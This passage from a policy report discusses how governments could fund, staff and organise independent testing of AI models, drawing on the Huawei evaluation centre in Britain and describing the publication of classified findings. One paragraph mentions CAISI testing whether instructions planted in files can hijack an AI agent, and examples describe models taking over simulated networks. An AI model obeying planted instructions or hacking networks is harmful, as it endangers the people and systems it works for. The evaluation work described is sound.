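Liu estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. Even the lowest first-year figure is more than the whole budget the administration requested for CAISI in 2027. The centres would need 38 to 58 staff-years, under 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the department to buy from such centres. They would spend 20 to 30 of those staff-years on 15 to 30 evaluations a year, or roughly one staff-year per evaluation. That is generous for a benchmark that covers only cyber ability, since the earlier staffing example allowed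 nine person-weeks per subject, and it would leave time for repeat runs. Liu's cost and staffing figures are rough estimates, and Liu says the department and the centres would need to make a formal one.

The centres' main weakness is their dependence on the Defense Department. The department, which includes the NSA, would pay the centres, assign their work and receive their reports. A centre that repeatedly contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. The centres would also use a benchmark they hadn't written, so they could find mistakes in how the test was run but might have little chance to object that it measured the wrong thing. Under the definition of independent evaluation used here, the centres would be independent of the developers but wouldn't fully control their own tests or findings. Liu concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated" but still considers them better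 than the present arrangement.

Two changes would make the centres more independent. A centre could add some of its own questions to the benchmark, and the congressional committees that oversee the NSA could receive the centre's report at the same time as the Director. It would be cheaper for the NSA to keep testing every model and for a centre to repeat a random fifth of the evaluations afterwards. The repeat evaluations would come too late to correct a particular decision, but they would show whether the agency kept making the same kind of mistake.

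Liu rejects CAISI for the role because it has too little money and staff and isn't one of the national security bodies that hold authority under the order. Two proposals from the Federation of American Scientists would reduce the dependence on the Defense Department. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* calls for a similar centre under the Commerce Department, and *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund independent assessors. Either organisation would need security clearances for its staff before it could work with the classified benchmark.

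### Wording a finding so that an official can act on it

A sound result can still lead to a bad decision if the official misunderstands it. "The model poses a moderate cyber risk" gives an official almost nothing to act on, because it leaves out what the model did and how sure the evaluators are. The French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to establish at the outset who will use the result, for what decision, and which results would change it. A finding for the threshold in the 30-day plan might read:

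The model took control of the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, with its filters off and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. This crosses the threshold of one in 10. The true success rate in this test is probably between 26% and 88%, and the score was still rising at the largest token budget. The evaluators have high confidence that the model can take over small, poorly defended networks. They have low confidence that it could take over a hospital with a security team, because the test network had no security team. They did not test the model on chemistry or biology. The developer changed the model after the test, and nobody has tested the new version.

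The wording distinguishes confidence in the measurement from confidence in what it means outside the test. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the model would perform against a security team. An official who needs to know that should ask for a different test.

A negative result needs even more care. "We found no evidence that the model can take over a network" could mean that it failed 100 attempts, that it failed three, or that nobody tried. After ten failures in ten attempts, the evaluators should write that the model failed every time but could still have a success rate as high as one in four. If they can't tell whether the model crossed the threshold, they should use a verdict like Liu's "undetermined", which would trigger the rule officials had already set for missing evidence.

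Before the finding goes out, someone outside the team should read it and say what they would do next. If the answer surprises the evaluators, they can still rewrite the finding.

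## Serving security agencies and civilian regulators from one facility

Different parts of government may need the same AI model tested. One official may have to warn hospitals about its hacking abilities, while a financial supervisor may have to find out whether lending software that banks built on it refuses loans unfairly. Few people can test AI well, and having one facility do both jobs would save money. However, the two clients want different things from a test and can act on different kinds of evidence.

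### What the two clients share and where they differ

Security agencies and civilian regulators both need a connection to the model, enough computing power for thousands of attempts, a harness to run the tests, and engineers who can tell a weak model from a broken test. They can often share the test too. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) describes how CAISI built a copy of an online office suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files to see whether planted instructions could hijack an AI agent. CAISI then published its improved code. An intelligence agency could fill such a copy with captured documents, and a financial supervisor could use customers' emails, without either having to write the software.

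The first difference is what to test. The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), explains that European guidelines treat every AI system that assesses creditworthiness for access to essential services as high-risk. Several AI systems count as one when together they can significantly influence a decision about a person. If a language model reads an applicant's payslips and another program calculates the score, the evaluator has to test them together.

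| | Security agency facing a hacking model | Financial supervisor examining a lending system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks, ideally before release | Months, often after lenders have started using it |
| Secrecy | Test questions, threat intelligence and often the result | The bank's data and its customers' details |
| Proof | A credible danger can justify a warning | Evidence that the bank can challenge and a court can review |
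| Publication | A summary at most | Penalties are usually public, routine findings often are not |
| People affected | Possible victims, who may never hear of the test | Applicants, who can complain and ask for reasons |

The biggest practical difference between security and civilian work is the standard of proof. One takeover of a simulated hospital network may be enough to justify a warning. But if a lending system refuses 20% of applicants from one group and 24% of equally creditworthy applicants from another, the supervisor would need about 1,700 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 from each group, the difference would look like chance.

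Courts also care about the tools that produced the evidence. NIST is developing a benchmark for deepfake detectors, which it wants to be "courtroom ready", and planned to release a first set of test material in September 2026. A forensic examiner has to tell a judge how often the detector is wrong, whereas a minister's office can check a suspicious call by ringing back.

A supervisor's evaluator also has to test things that a security agency might ignore. American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, while travellers on secret watchlists seldom have a similar right. The evaluator should therefore check that the reasons a lender's system gives are the ones that lowered the applicant's score.

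### Three ways to organise it

In a hypothetical example, the security agencies and the regulators each need 14 engineers, elicitation specialists and statisticians to keep a testing operation running. The security agencies also need 20 subject experts, and the regulators need 12. Two separate bodies would employ 60 people, while a shared one would employ 46, plus perhaps four cleared engineers to run a second copy of the harness on a classified network. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 for each technical post, sharing could save 10 posts, or $3.5 million a year.

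A single body with open and classified wings gets the full saving from sharing a facility. Engineers write the test harness in the open wing and carry a copy into the classified wing, and results come back only after a security review. Testers in the classified wing can warn their colleagues when a public test misses something attackers already do. But the two wings share a chief, a budget and a chain of command. When White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments, all readers, including civilian ones, lost those reports.

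A civilian body can instead lend staff and tools to the agencies. Its engineers might spend three weeks in an agency's building, setting up the testing software and training the people there. The agency then runs its own secret questions and keeps the results. The civilian body stays open, so it can publish and employ foreign researchers. But its staff may never learn how their tools performed, because the agency can't tell them. The evaluation also isn't independent if the agency is testing a system it has bought, even when the civilian body supplied the testing software.

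Separate bodies that share software and methods give a government the most independence and a second opinion. If a minister silences one, the other can still publish. The two can exchange open-source harnesses, report forms and retired questions without revealing secrets. However, this arrangement needs the most staff, and a small regulator is unlikely to find 14 good engineers. A fault in the shared harness would also distort both bodies' results.

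Lending seems the most sensible arrangement for a government with only a few dozen testers, provided the agency's testers work outside the unit that bought the system. A large government can afford separate bodies, and probably should fund them when one of its agencies both uses and judges the same models.

### What governments have built so far

The closest American example of a shared facility for security work is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it started in November 2024 with the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Members contribute experts and equipment, and they work together to develop tests and assess risks in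 subjects from nuclear security to conventional weapons. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part.

CAISI shares its methods with the taskforce's members and draws on their knowledge of weapons. But none of the founding members regulates consumer products or finance, and according to NIST's presentation, the taskforce has the goal of distributing findings to partners in the national security community. If the taskforce's chemists discovered that a popular chatbot gave dangerous advice about household products, a consumer regulator would have no obvious claim to the result.

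CAISI's partnership with the General Services Administration (GSA) serves civilian agencies as buyers of AI, not as regulators. The two signed a memorandum in March 2026 to support USAi, GSA's shared platform, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks, test tools in real federal workflows, and help write checklists that other agencies can use on their own. A benefits office could use these methods to choose a program that drafts letters. A bank supervisor could reuse some of them, but the memorandum doesn't provide any help with examining banks.

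NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform, launched in July 2026, is closer to a facility open to anyone. A data provider contributes a dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. NIST runs the models that providers submit and publishes each named model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. A hospital regulator could find out how leading models handle its records without running the tests itself or giving developers the data.

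The platform is still very small. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes starting with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in video. NIST will at first choose datasets partly for how easy they are to add, which may put agencies with messy records at a disadvantage. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST promises to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, the US category for sensitive but unclassified material. But the road map lists adequate security for operational data of that kind as an aim for the finished platform. An agency should settle this with NIST before it sends anything. Classified data would need a separate copy of the platform.

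NIST's evaluation results aren't endorsements, and NIST warns against assuming that a model will do as well on new tasks as on those tested. Agencies with unusual needs will therefore have to design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage NIST method for this, which a bank supervisor and an air force could both follow while keeping their tests separate.

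In Britain, AISI has no regulatory powers and serves regulators mostly by publishing. A regulator can download AISI's harness, Inspect, and dozens of ready-made evaluations, and the Financial Conduct Authority could read AISI's assessment of Mythos Preview as soon as AISI published it. The published record contains much less about tests that AISI has run at a regulator's request. A regulator without technical staff may be unable to turn a finding about simulated networks into a question for a particular bank.

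In France, PEReN, the state's centre of expertise for digital regulation, employs data scientists who help regulators examine online platforms and algorithms, but the regulators keep the power to decide and punish. PEReN, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the national measurement laboratory LNE all belong to the evaluation institute INESIA. LNE (2025) claims more than 15 years of experience in measuring AI and over 1,500 evaluations, in fields such as language, images and robotics. A regulator can therefore call on experienced testers who don't belong to a security agency.

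These French bodies also share methods with the military. ANSSI published a guide to AI cyber risks for the Paris summit of February 2025. Its French signatories included the defence ministry's AI agency, the data protection regulator, PEReN and LNE. Agreeing on general guidance is much easier than sharing findings, and it isn't public whether PEReN receives anything from ANSSI's classified work.

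### The Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a British telecoms laboratory, is the fullest precedent for secret testing with public reports. It opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between the government and Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Its staff looked for weaknesses in Huawei products that British phone and internet companies used or had ordered. They worked for both the government's cybersecurity experts and the companies running the networks.

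Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff. ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013) reports that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee thought the centre's benefits did not "outweigh the risks of Huawei effectively policing themselves". The centre was still approaching full operation at the time, more than seven years after BT gave Huawei the contract that had caused the concern.

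The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) records that the committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the centre's staff. The government's review rejected this because, according to Softpedia's *The spy agency will not be in charge of employing staff* (2013), the reviewers feared that staff Huawei did not employ would lose full access to its products, code and engineers. Evaluators of frontier models face much the same choice between independence from the developer and access to it.

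The government instead imposed controls on the centre. GCHQ directed the appointment of its senior managers, and permanent staff had to pass Developed Vetting, the clearance that intelligence officers hold. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre annually to the National Security Adviser. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes the arrangement in 2020, when the centre had 39 staff. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Officials and network companies also had seats. The board aimed for consensus, but GCHQ could settle disputes.

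The government also paid vetted accountants from Ernst & Young to check each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. In the audit for 2020 they found that six of nine hardware requests had arrived late, a problem they had also reported in earlier years. The letter that gave the centre's director control over money and hiring had expired on 20 December, and Huawei renewed it late. The board concluded that neither lapse had damaged the centre's independence. The audit did not cover the quality of the testing, which the NCSC reviewed separately.

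The NCSC also had to keep control over which products the centre examined. In 2020 a contractual matter limited that choice in practice, and the board insisted that no contract should do so. A government that tests AI under an agreement with the developer would need the same control, or the developer could offer its least dangerous model and withhold the others.

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) lists 42 product evaluations in 2019 and four studies of whole network installations. The centre examined every relevant product at least once every two years. Its staff could read Huawei's source code, but they first had to establish that this code produced the software running in British networks. Huawei demonstrated the match for eight product versions in 2020, ten years after the centre opened. It would be far simpler to check that a deployed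 AI model is the one evaluated, by comparing fingerprints of the weights.

The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. For 2017–18 it could give "only limited assurance", the phrase it used in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, meaning that the testers could find faults but could not be confident that Huawei's way of writing software would stop producing them. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the 2019 report repeated the finding and ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause. The board again gave only limited assurance in its 2020 report. By the end of that year Huawei had repaired every vulnerability the centre had reported, but the board saw no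 overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality.

HCSEC would not meet the definition of independent evaluation used here, because Huawei both built the equipment and employed the testers. Yet HCSEC's board, which had a Huawei executive as deputy chair, published damaging findings about the company year after year. This is good evidence that outside control of appointments, the test programme and reporting can offset substantial vendor funding, though it doesn't prove that the testers found everything.

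The findings affected policy less than their severity might suggest. In July 2020 the NCSC advised networks to stop buying certain Huawei products because new American sanctions might leave testers unable to vouch for them. The oversight board had no input into that year's decisions.

### Turning a classified finding into a public summary

A classified finding about an AI model is useless to a hospital manager or a bank supervisor until someone rewrites it. Suppose a secret test shows that a model can take over a hospital network through an unrepaired flaw in one make of scanner, and that a foreign intelligence service already uses this flaw. The report contains intelligence about the service, a working attack, reusable test questions and the developer's confidential information. An orderly release would go through these steps:

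1. The evaluators mark every paragraph with its level of secrecy and the organisation that owns the secret.
2. They write a new text for the public reader instead of blacking out the old one. American intelligence agencies call such a text a tearline.
3. Each owner approves the text or proposes different wording by a fixed date. The developer may correct facts and protect trade secrets but has no veto over the conclusion.
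4. A security reviewer checks whether harmless details reveal a secret in combination. "Hospital", "scanner" and the date of the next software update might together identify the flaw.
5. A cleared person who wrote neither version confirms that the public one is no more and no less confident than the original.
6. An official signs it and sets a date for releasing more, perhaps once the manufacturer has repaired the scanner.

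The summary might read: "A current AI model can take over small hospital networks after obtaining an ordinary login. Hospitals should separate medical devices from office computers this month. Testers have not tried the model against a hospital with a security team." A manager can act on this without knowing which make of scanner or which foreign service was involved.

The Huawei board shows that a security body can include its conclusions in a public report. Its members, including Huawei's, unanimously approved the 2020 and 2021 reports and found that neither needed a confidential annex. The 2021 report discussed serious flaws in equipment for home connections, which Huawei had already fixed. Much of the rest of the report concerned the general quality of engineering, which is of little use to an attacker.

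A regulator can't penalise a company on the basis of a summary of classified test results, because the company couldn't challenge evidence it wasn't allowed to see. The regulator can use the summary as a reason to commission an open test with unclassified questions, and rely on that result. This takes longer, so it would work poorly in an emergency, but it gives both sides evidence they can argue over in court.

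### Systems that the EU AI Act leaves out

A regulator may also have no legal right to examine a system. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that organisations sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private contractor. The usual justification is that the EU treaties leave national security to member states. The Act's preamble also describes international law as a more suitable framework for the use of force.

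Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers software sold to both an intelligence service and a police force, as well as a military system that the police later adopt. The Act covers policing and treats many police uses of AI as high-risk. But if an intelligence service commissions face-matching software for itself alone, the regulators who enforce the Act may never see it, even if it makes the same mistakes as software the police use.

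Some civilian oversight of police systems will need cleared staff too. When a police force develops a high-risk system itself, the Act lets it keep the technical documents on its own premises, where only regulators' staff with the required clearance may read them. A regulator with two cleared inspectors could borrow a tester from a shared facility, as long as that tester had not evaluated the system for the police.

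A shared facility could also pass lessons between security and civilian testing. If its classified staff found that a face-matching program failed on pictures taken from above, they could send regulators an unclassified note about the camera angle without naming the intelligence service involved. Officials would have to agree beforehand when the facility must send such a note and who may block it. Testing at the facility would not bring an excluded system under the Act, and ministers shouldn't present it as a substitute for legal oversight.

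### Objections to a shared facility

Critics can reasonably fear that security work would crowd out work on bias and consumer harm. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it announced that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Under the American AI Action Plan, NIST is to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. CAISI's stated priorities in March 2026 were spreading and securing American AI and tracking competition with China. At the Huawei centre, the oversight board did not cover products with no bearing on national security, so a fault that only overcharged customers would have been outside its remit.

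The best way to keep security requests from crowding out civilian work is to give civilian work its own people and budget. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from CAISI, runs a programme on the positive and negative effects of AI in use. NIST's face recognition tests have long served both border agencies and people worried about unequal error rates. In a shared facility that can complete 24 full evaluations a year, regulators might normally get 12. If urgent security requests rose to 22, regulators would get two. Reserving eight slots for regulators, which only the head of civilian testing could give up, would keep some civilian work going in such a year. Security officials would dislike this rule in a crisis, and they might be right about a particular case, so it should let them borrow a slot but require them to return it.

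Developers may also withhold information from a body that works closely with regulators. For example, a company that gives CAISI access to a model without safeguards might stop if a consumer agency could use the transcripts to fine it. This objection is plausible but hard to test. ENISA's long wait for Mythos 5 is weak evidence for it, because American restrictions contributed to the delay.

The United States has dealt with a similar fear in aviation. Since 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected confidential safety reports from pilots on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons, and the regulator may not use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. An AI facility could promise that regulators would get its files only with the developer's consent or through their own legal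 powers. Anonymity would be much harder to provide because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots.

The Huawei case suggests that commercial interest can overcome a company's reluctance. Huawei wanted to keep selling in Britain, so it showed its source code to testers who reported to a board led by an intelligence official. A government that buys a lot of AI has some of the same power over AI companies. A small country that buys little may have to rely on confidentiality to persuade them.

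The third objection is that secrecy would spread from the classified work to everything else. Hickok sees the halt to CAISI's public reports as evidence that this has already begun, and calls the halt censorship. But the seven reports on Huawei are evidence that secrecy need not spread, because the security officials who ran the board kept publishing criticism.

But those reports stopped, although the centre was still working. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, says that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve publication, and that no report had appeared since 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* later reported that the government had closed the committee and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements". The board's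 terms of reference had always let the National Security Adviser decide who received its reports, so a change of mind was enough to end seven years of publication. A law could require a shared facility to publish an unclassified report every year, and to tell the legislature in writing whenever it leaves something out for security reasons.
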